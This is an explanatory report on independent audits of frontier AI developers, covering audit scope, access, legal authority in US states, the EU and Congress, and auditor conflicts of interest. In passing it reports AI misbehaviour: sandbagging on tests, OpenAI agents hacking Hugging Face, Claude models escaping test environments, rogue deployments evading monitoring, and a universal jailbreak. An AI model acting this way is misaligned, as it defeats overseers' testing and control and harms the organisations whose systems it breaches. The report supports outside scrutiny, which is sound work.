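# Independent audits of frontier AI developers: scope, access and the keeping of records

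## What an independent audit of an AI developer is

In an independent audit of an AI developer, an outside organisation checks the company's claims about the safety and security of its AI, and the practices behind those claims. Unlike product reviewers or ordinary academic testers, the auditors see information the company keeps from the public. This report covers audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

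Financial auditors have long read confidential accounts and published conclusions that investors can use, and aviation and food safety have their own forms of auditing. Audits of AI developers are only a few years old. A small number of non-profits and government institutes do most of the work, on terms that developers mostly accept voluntarily. They may be called evaluators, third-party assessors or external testers, but "auditor" covers them all.

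### What auditors examine

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training changes the weights over weeks or months, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Auditors care which checkpoint they have because two checkpoints with the same product name can behave differently, and a result from an early one may not hold for the one the company releases.

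Customers rarely use a model on its own. The developer adds standing instructions, filters that block certain requests and answers, and tools such as a web browser. People in the field call a model an agent when it has tools and a long task and chooses its own next steps.

A transcript is the stored record of one model run: the inputs, the outputs, the use of tools and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning. The reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought. It can help explain results that look the same from the outside. For example, a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, or it may have detected the test and underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave several outside organisations direct access to GPT-5's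 chain of thought, which let them look for such cases. The chain of thought may not reflect everything that went on inside the model, so it can suggest why a model failed but can't prove it.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as work with two parts. Outsiders rigorously check whether what a developer claims about safety and security is true, and they evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep, secure access to non-public information.

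Most people in the field use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do, though Brundage and colleagues also use it for the study of whole organisations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, defines the main types in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs certain tasks. Propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way, such as deceptively. In safeguard testing, people attack the model's protections to find weak points.

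The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is a capability evaluation that scores how well a model handles virology problems. OpenAI counts it among the outside tests of GPT-5. Nobody can tell from that score alone whether the developer's filters work or whether releasing the model is a good idea. In any evaluation, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is also very hard to know whether results mean much outside the settings of the test.

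Verification is narrower than an audit and checks only whether a specific claim is true. For example, if a company states how much computation it used to train a model, a verifier with access to the machine logs can check the figure. Little verification happens yet, which Brundage and colleagues attribute partly to companies making claims that are often too vague to check. They think auditors should also hold a company to its own written policies, the law and good industry practice, because a company could always pass verification by making a vague claim, such as that it thought about safety before a release.

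An audit brings these activities together and ends in a conclusion about the developer's claims or practices. In October 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, published a review of a report in which Anthropic had assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined Anthropic's method and evidence, including evaluation results, descriptions of safeguards and information about how the company had deployed the models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. Yet they also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not exist at the end of 2025. These statements seem to conflict, probably because the full definition describes a goal. Audits already happen in a looser sense, if the term covers any outside check of a developer's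 safety claims that uses non-public information.

### Who controls the conclusions

Developers test their own models before release. Their staff know the systems best and have the most computing power available, but they work for a company that also wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues note that this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and that close teams tend to dismiss their own doubts.

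Hiring outsiders removes only part of that pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors (some decline) and says that no payment depends on the result. But OpenAI's published contract excerpts require a tester's research to be "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing" before publication. They also treat anything the tester creates or discovers with an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy, and several testers have published after such a review, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on an earlier model, o1. Still, a reader who sees only the approved reports cannot tell whether OpenAI rejected others.

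The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside assessments by function. Some confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the method. Others test the same safety claims with different methods. A third kind supplies expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks. A biologist who helps a company design its own biology test may improve it a good deal, but the test is still the company's, so commissioned work of this kind is hardly a check at all.

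For an audit to be independent in a useful sense, the auditor must decide the findings and be free to publish them. The agreements behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to this than earlier ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part without a right to approve the public report. However, they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have left the project silently before approving such information for use. METR says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected its judgement calls, including how hard it resisted redactions. An auditor's control over its conclusions is therefore a matter of degree and depends only partly on the contract.

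### One model or the whole company

Many outside checks concern a single model, usually around the time of its release. Such a check can be right about the model and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they describe four ways to commit it:

- The auditor examines a well-behaved public product, while an internal tool with wider permissions goes unexamined.
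- The developer changes the settings after the test. A new tool or a looser filter can alter what the same checkpoint does in practice.
- Components that are safe alone turn out to be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps with them inside a long chain of automated steps.
- The public service is secure but the storage of the weights is not, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

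They propose to fix this by auditing the company as a whole. The auditor would examine its models and systems, its computing hardware and how the company allocates it, and its governance, meaning who decides what and how the company responds when something goes wrong.

Release-based testing most obviously misses models that only the company's own staff use. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered these models. For the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and told it how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR then assessed whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without people knowing about it or allowing it. It considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly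 could start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. Testing the models alone could not have supported that conclusion, because opportunity depends on what the company's monitoring would catch. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

Auditing a developer takes more time and staff, for both the auditor and the company, than testing a single model. The auditor also has to know that the list of models and training runs is complete, which is difficult because the company draws up the list. A single-model test mostly avoids this problem.

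### Who the auditors are

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff between them who work on frontier AI. These names recur:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI agents can do on their own and the risk that developers lose control of them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them.
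- Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming. Its current work at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, concerns whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- Transluce is a research non-profit that will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, that is, of whether models behave as people intend.
- SecureBio is a non-profit that measures what models can do in biology.
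- AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) is a US think tank that tries, in the words of Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, to make third-party auditing "effective and universal".
- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models, in some cases before release.
- The US CAISI (Center for AI Standards and Innovation) is its American counterpart.

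Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. They know the obstacles to auditing first-hand, but they also stand to benefit from more of it.

### A short history

METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (March 2023) describes tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The group that is now METR ran them while it was part of the Alignment Research Center. It tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and acquire resources autonomously. The testers had early access to several versions of GPT-4, but not to the final version that OpenAI released. OpenAI reported that they also could not fine-tune the model (train it further).

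From 2024 the British and American institutes reached agreements with developers and then tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. In 2025 auditors also began to review the companies' written risk assessments, and METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report that October. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI on the principle that AI companies should not grade their own homework, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) put it.

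In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. METR investigated the first case with Redwood Research and took up the second, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In September both companies promised to host embedded evaluators, members of an auditor's staff who work inside the developer with some of an employee's access. Six companies also signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

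Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. It then brought in METR, as UA.News reported in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

### The information problem

An outsider needs a company's confidential information to check its safety claims. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because model weights are a target for thieves and a full description of a safeguard would help anyone who wants to break it. Publishing everything would therefore create new risks, and many readers could not interpret the material. Brundage and colleagues also expect public information to become less useful over time, as companies keep some dangerous systems for internal use and publish less about the risks of other systems.

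An auditor can read a developer's confidential material and publish a conclusion that other people can use. METR did this on a small scale when it read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. But the public has to trust that the auditor saw enough, and under voluntary arrangements the developer largely decides how much the auditor sees. As of late 2025, most outside testers had no more access than an ordinary customer, and those with more depended on the company's goodwill to get it again for the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

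Developers want business customers, governments and insurers to trust them, and an audit can help only if people believe the auditor. But a narrow audit with a favourable result may still win much of that trust, as long as readers cannot tell what the auditor asked to see and did not get.

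## Who can require an audit

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States requires frontier AI developers to allow an independent audit. Illinois has passed a law that will require this from 2028. In the European Union, the Commission can already demand documents and access to models, and it can fine a company that refuses.

The best test of an audit right is what happens if the company refuses. By that test, a company's own pledge provides the weakest authority for an audit and EU law the strongest, although EU law gives its powers to a regulator and does not require anyone to hire an auditor.

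### Pledges and the White House Accord

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to host embedded evaluators, but their promises gave auditors no rights. Each company chose the terms of its promise and can change them. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic acknowledges that standards for the evaluators' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, so it would be hard to tell whether the company had broken its promise.

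The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat a false public statement, including a broken promise, as a deceptive practice, and it has often done so over privacy promises. Its settlements sometimes require outside checks. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement, for example, required regular reviews by an independent assessor. The FTC has opened an inquiry into the AI developers, and a similar settlement could in principle require one of them to be audited before the Illinois law does, though FTC cases tend to take years.

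The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 adds political weight to the pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it and committed to independent external auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's report on the signing describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A signatory that turned an auditor away would risk bad press and a quarrel with the White House, but it would not break any law.

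### Contracts

A contract gives the auditor enforceable rights, but only the ones the company has agreed to. The 2026 agreements for embedded evaluators are contracts of this kind. If a company agrees in a contract to provide the transcripts of certain training runs and then withholds them, the auditor can sue.

Suing a developer that refuses access is a poor remedy in practice. Courts usually award money for a loss, and an auditor that works unpaid would struggle to show that it lost money because of a missing transcript. A lawsuit would also last far longer than the few weeks before a model release, and it would probably end the relationship the auditor depends on for future access. The contract may even permit the refusal, as when the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report kept the right to leave silently.

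Customers and insurers could also use contracts to require an audit as a condition of buying from a developer or insuring it. This may be the strongest pressure available without a law, but it depends on customers being willing to go elsewhere.

### Government evaluators

Even the UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI test models before release only with the companies' permission. An executive order of 2 June 2026 kept this testing voluntary in the United States. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

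The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how little a government evaluator can require. After six hours of expert work, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own external testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration, but OpenAI released the model anyway. The fix may well have worked, but the public had only the company's word for it. OpenAI had no duty to wait for the institute or follow its advice.

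The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible extension of another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace such a review, which is plausible for weapons-related tests that rely on classified knowledge.

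### State laws

Neither California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) nor New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) requires audits. Both require the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties. A developer could comply by describing very little outside testing.

These laws can still make a developer's pledge to be audited legally binding. The developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if it does not. If a developer commits in its framework to having an outside auditor examine each major model, it breaks the law by skipping the audit. It can amend the framework first to remove the commitment, but it must then publish the change and its reasons.

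Two other California bills deal with the market for auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and gain some protection in lawsuits if certified. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither text required frontier AI developers to undergo an audit. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have done so, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

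The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the Californian and New York template and adds an annual independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require such audits of large frontier developers.

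The audit duty covers a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, such a company must hire an auditor every year. The state neither appoints nor licenses the auditor, who must be competent and have no financial interest in the company. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028.

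The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosures, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover, including the risks of models that only the company's own staff use, but the developer decides what to promise on each. A company that promises less will therefore find it easier to pass, and the auditor has no duty to say whether the promises are good enough.

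The auditor may demand "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The access clause does not mention staff interviews or use of the models. An auditor could argue that nobody can assess internal controls from documents alone, but a developer could contest that. The developer may also forbid the auditor from taking notes or making copies, and require the auditor to read everything on its premises.

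If a developer doesn't have an audit done, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Withholding a key document from the auditor probably counts as a violation too, because the penalty clause covers failure to have an audit performed "as required", and the access rules are part of those requirements. But withholding is harder to penalize, because neither the auditor nor a member of the public can enforce the Act. The attorney general's office would have to learn that the document was withheld and decide to act, and the Act entitles the office only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

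### EU law

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Illinois, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. These providers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

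Instead it gives powers to the Commission, which has been able to enforce this part of the Act since 2 August 2026:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documentation the Act prescribes and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint outside experts to do the work and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
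- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that refuses the information or the access, or supplies misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with $20 billion in turnover could thus face a fine of up to $600 million for a refusal that might cost it $1 million in Illinois. An expert appointed by the Commission has stronger legal backing than any other outside evaluator of frontier AI today. But the Commission decides whether to evaluate, and no model or company is evaluated routinely. Articles 91 and 92 also do not mention staff interviews or site visits, which an auditor needs to judge how a company works in practice.

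The Commission's Code of Practice for these models partly fills the gap. Developers sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. Because there are so few auditors, developers may be able to use the second exception fairly often. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show its compliance another way.

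The Code also provides that the evaluators will get "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, so an evaluator has little to cite when a developer offers a few days of ordinary customer access.

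### The federal FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. The bill would create two kinds of outside check.

The first is an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, starting a year after enactment. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would cover well-funded companies with relatively little revenue. The auditor would have access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents.

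The second check would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Such a company would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether its framework and safety practices are adequate, which goes well beyond checking compliance. Under the bill, risk reduction is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a demanding task for a technical auditor, who would have to estimate the benefits as well as the dangers.

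The verifier would report at least every six months to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the company could not hold back a bad report. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments, for instance after a serious incident. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. The bill makes refusing access a violation in itself, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

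None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to House committees on 23 July and records no vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would override only state laws less strict than itself, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

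If the current Congress does not pass Trahan's bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse, and she or another member would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If a federal audit law at least as strict as the Illinois one passes, Illinois can accept compliance with it in place of its own rules.

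| Source of authority | Who must accept an audit | Who audits | From when | What the auditor may demand | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Nobody; the company volunteers | Whoever the company invites | When the company chooses | Whatever the company offers | Bad publicity; possibly an FTC case |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, without legal force | An independent external auditor | Signed 29 September 2026 | No legally enforceable access | Political pressure |
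| Contract | The company that signs | The auditor that signs | The agreed date | What the contract lists | A lawsuit, usually for money |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Nobody, unless the company's own framework promises an audit | As the framework provides | January 2026; January 2027 | As the framework provides | State penalties for breaking the framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | A competent third party that the company hires | 1 January 2028, then yearly | Materials reasonably necessary | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
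| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, if the Commission so decides | The Commission or experts it appoints | 2 August 2026 | Documents, information, model access, source code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill only) | Large and very large developers | A third party; for the largest, also a licensed verifier | A year after enactment; for verifiers, a year after the first suitable licence | Materials, records, staff, systems | Up to $1 million per day |

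### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with the resident examiners whom US regulators place inside large banks. Their daily work is similar in that both follow decisions as the company makes them, so they can notice things that a yearly visit would miss.

Under the National Bank Act, an examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. The examiner's agency can issue subpoenas, order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, and remove its executives. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

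A contract can give an embedded evaluator the same desk, documents and conversations with staff that a bank examiner has, but not the power to put people under oath, demand documents the company has decided to withhold, or stop a release. When an examiner asks an awkward question, the bank knows what the agency can do next. An embedded evaluator can only complain to management, publish if the contract allows it, or leave.

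The evaluator may have one advantage over a bank examiner, which is the freedom to speak publicly. Bank examination reports are confidential by law, so the public seldom learns what an examiner found. Strong powers also don't guarantee that supervisors will use them. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

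The licensed verifiers of the FRONTIER Act would fall between the two. They would have a legal right of access and could report directly to an official who can issue orders, but the company would still hire them. Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for a National AI Charter Act comes closest to the banking model. AI companies would need a public charter to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal has not yet introduced it as a bill.

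### Should audits stay voluntary for now?

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack within weeks because OpenAI gave them access. Illinois passed its law the same summer, but the audits it requires start about a year and a half later.

Voluntary schemes also leave room to experiment. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly while it discusses pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Comparing the two may teach people something about funding audits that a legislature would have had to guess. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI doesn't have settled standards yet. If a law fixed detailed tests now, companies might have to keep passing them for years after they became obsolete.

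The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and leave the choice of methods to them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because it lets the methods change as models do. The bill also allows for a possible shortage of auditors by delaying the verifiers' duty until one of them has a licence and the capacity to take on work.

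But a voluntary system works worst where it is most needed, because a careless developer can decline to take part and a careful one can end the arrangement when the findings threaten a valuable release. Competition makes this more likely, since a company that waits for its auditor may lose customers to one that has none. The arguments about speed and experiment support using voluntary audits while better rules develop, but they don't support letting companies refuse indefinitely. A law that starts in 2028 already leaves time to experiment.

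Compulsory audits also have problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in a September paper that auditors may come to serve the companies they check, and that costly rules can protect large firms from new rivals. The Illinois revenue threshold reduces the second risk by exempting small developers. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, also says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools to back them. In Illinois, a developer whose audit goes badly must publish the redacted report and may face a penalty if it broke its own framework, but the Act does not require it to follow the auditor's recommendations or delay a release.

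## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that volunteers for an audit chooses its own auditor and may also pay for the audit. The Illinois Act keeps this arrangement, and the federal FRONTIER Act would too, although it would require some of the auditors to hold a licence. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors and many other kinds of auditor. This arrangement gives auditors a reason to please the company they are checking, and a field experiment in India has measured how much harm that can do.

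### How auditors come to depend on the company

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy this year, and a company that can shop around will tend to find the lenient ones. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC (2026) that auditors who rely on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". (Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, so he has a stake in the licensing he recommends.)

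Credit ratings offer some evidence that who pays for an assessment can affect its result. The economists Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

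Other contracts with the same client can influence an auditor more than the audit fee. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it audited Enron's books, and that it ignored signs of fraud. They also expect conflicts of interest among individual assessors. Some of the people qualified to assess a model have worked for a developer and still hold shares that they can't yet sell, and others may hope to work for one later. These interests can affect a report even if nobody lies, because assessors may give the company the benefit of the doubt a little too often.

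An auditor that refuses fees avoids the financial pressure but still depends on the company to grant access again. METR takes no fees, yet it admits that the need for good relations affected its drafting. A financial auditor that loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies, but there are so few frontier developers that an auditor who loses access to one can no longer examine a large part of the field.

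### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

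Duflo and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits, and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
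- Staff of engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules to see how honest the ordinary audits were. About 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles from boilers, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, but 59% were over it in the back-checks. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

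Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Within the same firm, reports were more truthful when the factory did not choose or pay the auditor and someone checked the auditor's work. The researchers could therefore rule out the explanation that more honest firms had joined the new system.

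The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a factory could still pay the auditor on the side, and without random assignment, an auditor could still win clients by being known as lenient.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors, and frontier AI differs from factory pollution in several relevant ways.

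Random assignment works best with many auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more firms wanted to join than the experiment could use. Frontier AI has a handful of auditors with different specialities, so choosing at random between SecureBio and METR for a study of biological weapons would make no sense. Someone other than the developer could still choose among the auditors with the right skills. That would probably keep much of the benefit, because the developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

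Back-checks would work for part of an audit. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests on the same checkpoint with the same settings, if the developer had kept both. But auditors also make judgements, such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a rogue deployment, and two honest auditors may disagree. It would be hard to pay auditors for accuracy on such questions without an agreed answer to check theirs against.

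The 80% figure almost certainly doesn't transfer to AI audits. Gujarat's auditors often made up their readings, while bias in AI audits probably affects which questions auditors ask and how strongly they word the answers. Such bias may do less damage to any one report, but it's harder to detect. The factories also had reason to fear their regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. American AI developers face nothing similar after a bad audit, so they have less reason to change their behaviour.

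The failure of Gujarat's old system may be the more useful lesson, because its audits were largely corrupt even though it had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a certificate. Lawmakers are turning to similar measures for AI, such as the FRONTIER Act's licences and the state register of AI auditors in a bill that California's governor signed in September. These may keep out incompetent auditors, but they're unlikely to do much about leniency if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and nobody repeats any of the auditor's work.

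### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that it would pay Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), assessing alignment, and testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, far more than any non-profit auditor has.

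Anthropic and Accenture already did a good deal of business together. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large companies, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damning report on Claude would therefore hurt a product that Accenture's consultants recommend to clients. Accenture has the same kind of conflict of interest as Andersen had at Enron, though there is no sign that it has softened a finding.

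Accenture is a very large firm, so it would survive losing one developer's fee more easily than a small specialist would. Its agreement with Anthropic isn't exclusive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also means that Accenture sells the products of two of the developers it might audit.

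Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company had already proposed this in a policy framework in June. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so, but the temporary arrangement may be hard to replace. After five years and $2 billion, Accenture could have more trained evaluators than anyone else, and a new fund would have to hire them or train its own.

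### METR and free use of models

METR refuses payment, but it accepts free tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that developers count to measure and charge for the use of a model. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that stopped providing them would disrupt METR's other work as well as the audit. Donors could pay for the tokens instead, but they could not buy early access to an unreleased model.

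METR relies mainly on donations. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by TED, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for joint work on testing models before release (RAND 2024). Donations mean METR doesn't need fees from developers, but donors may have interests of their own. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

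The most widely read version of this criticism comes from the Substack author Kevin Bass, who claims that Anthropic shares linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund foundations that support METR. Protos repeats the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but says it hasn't evaluated it. Moskovitz says that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

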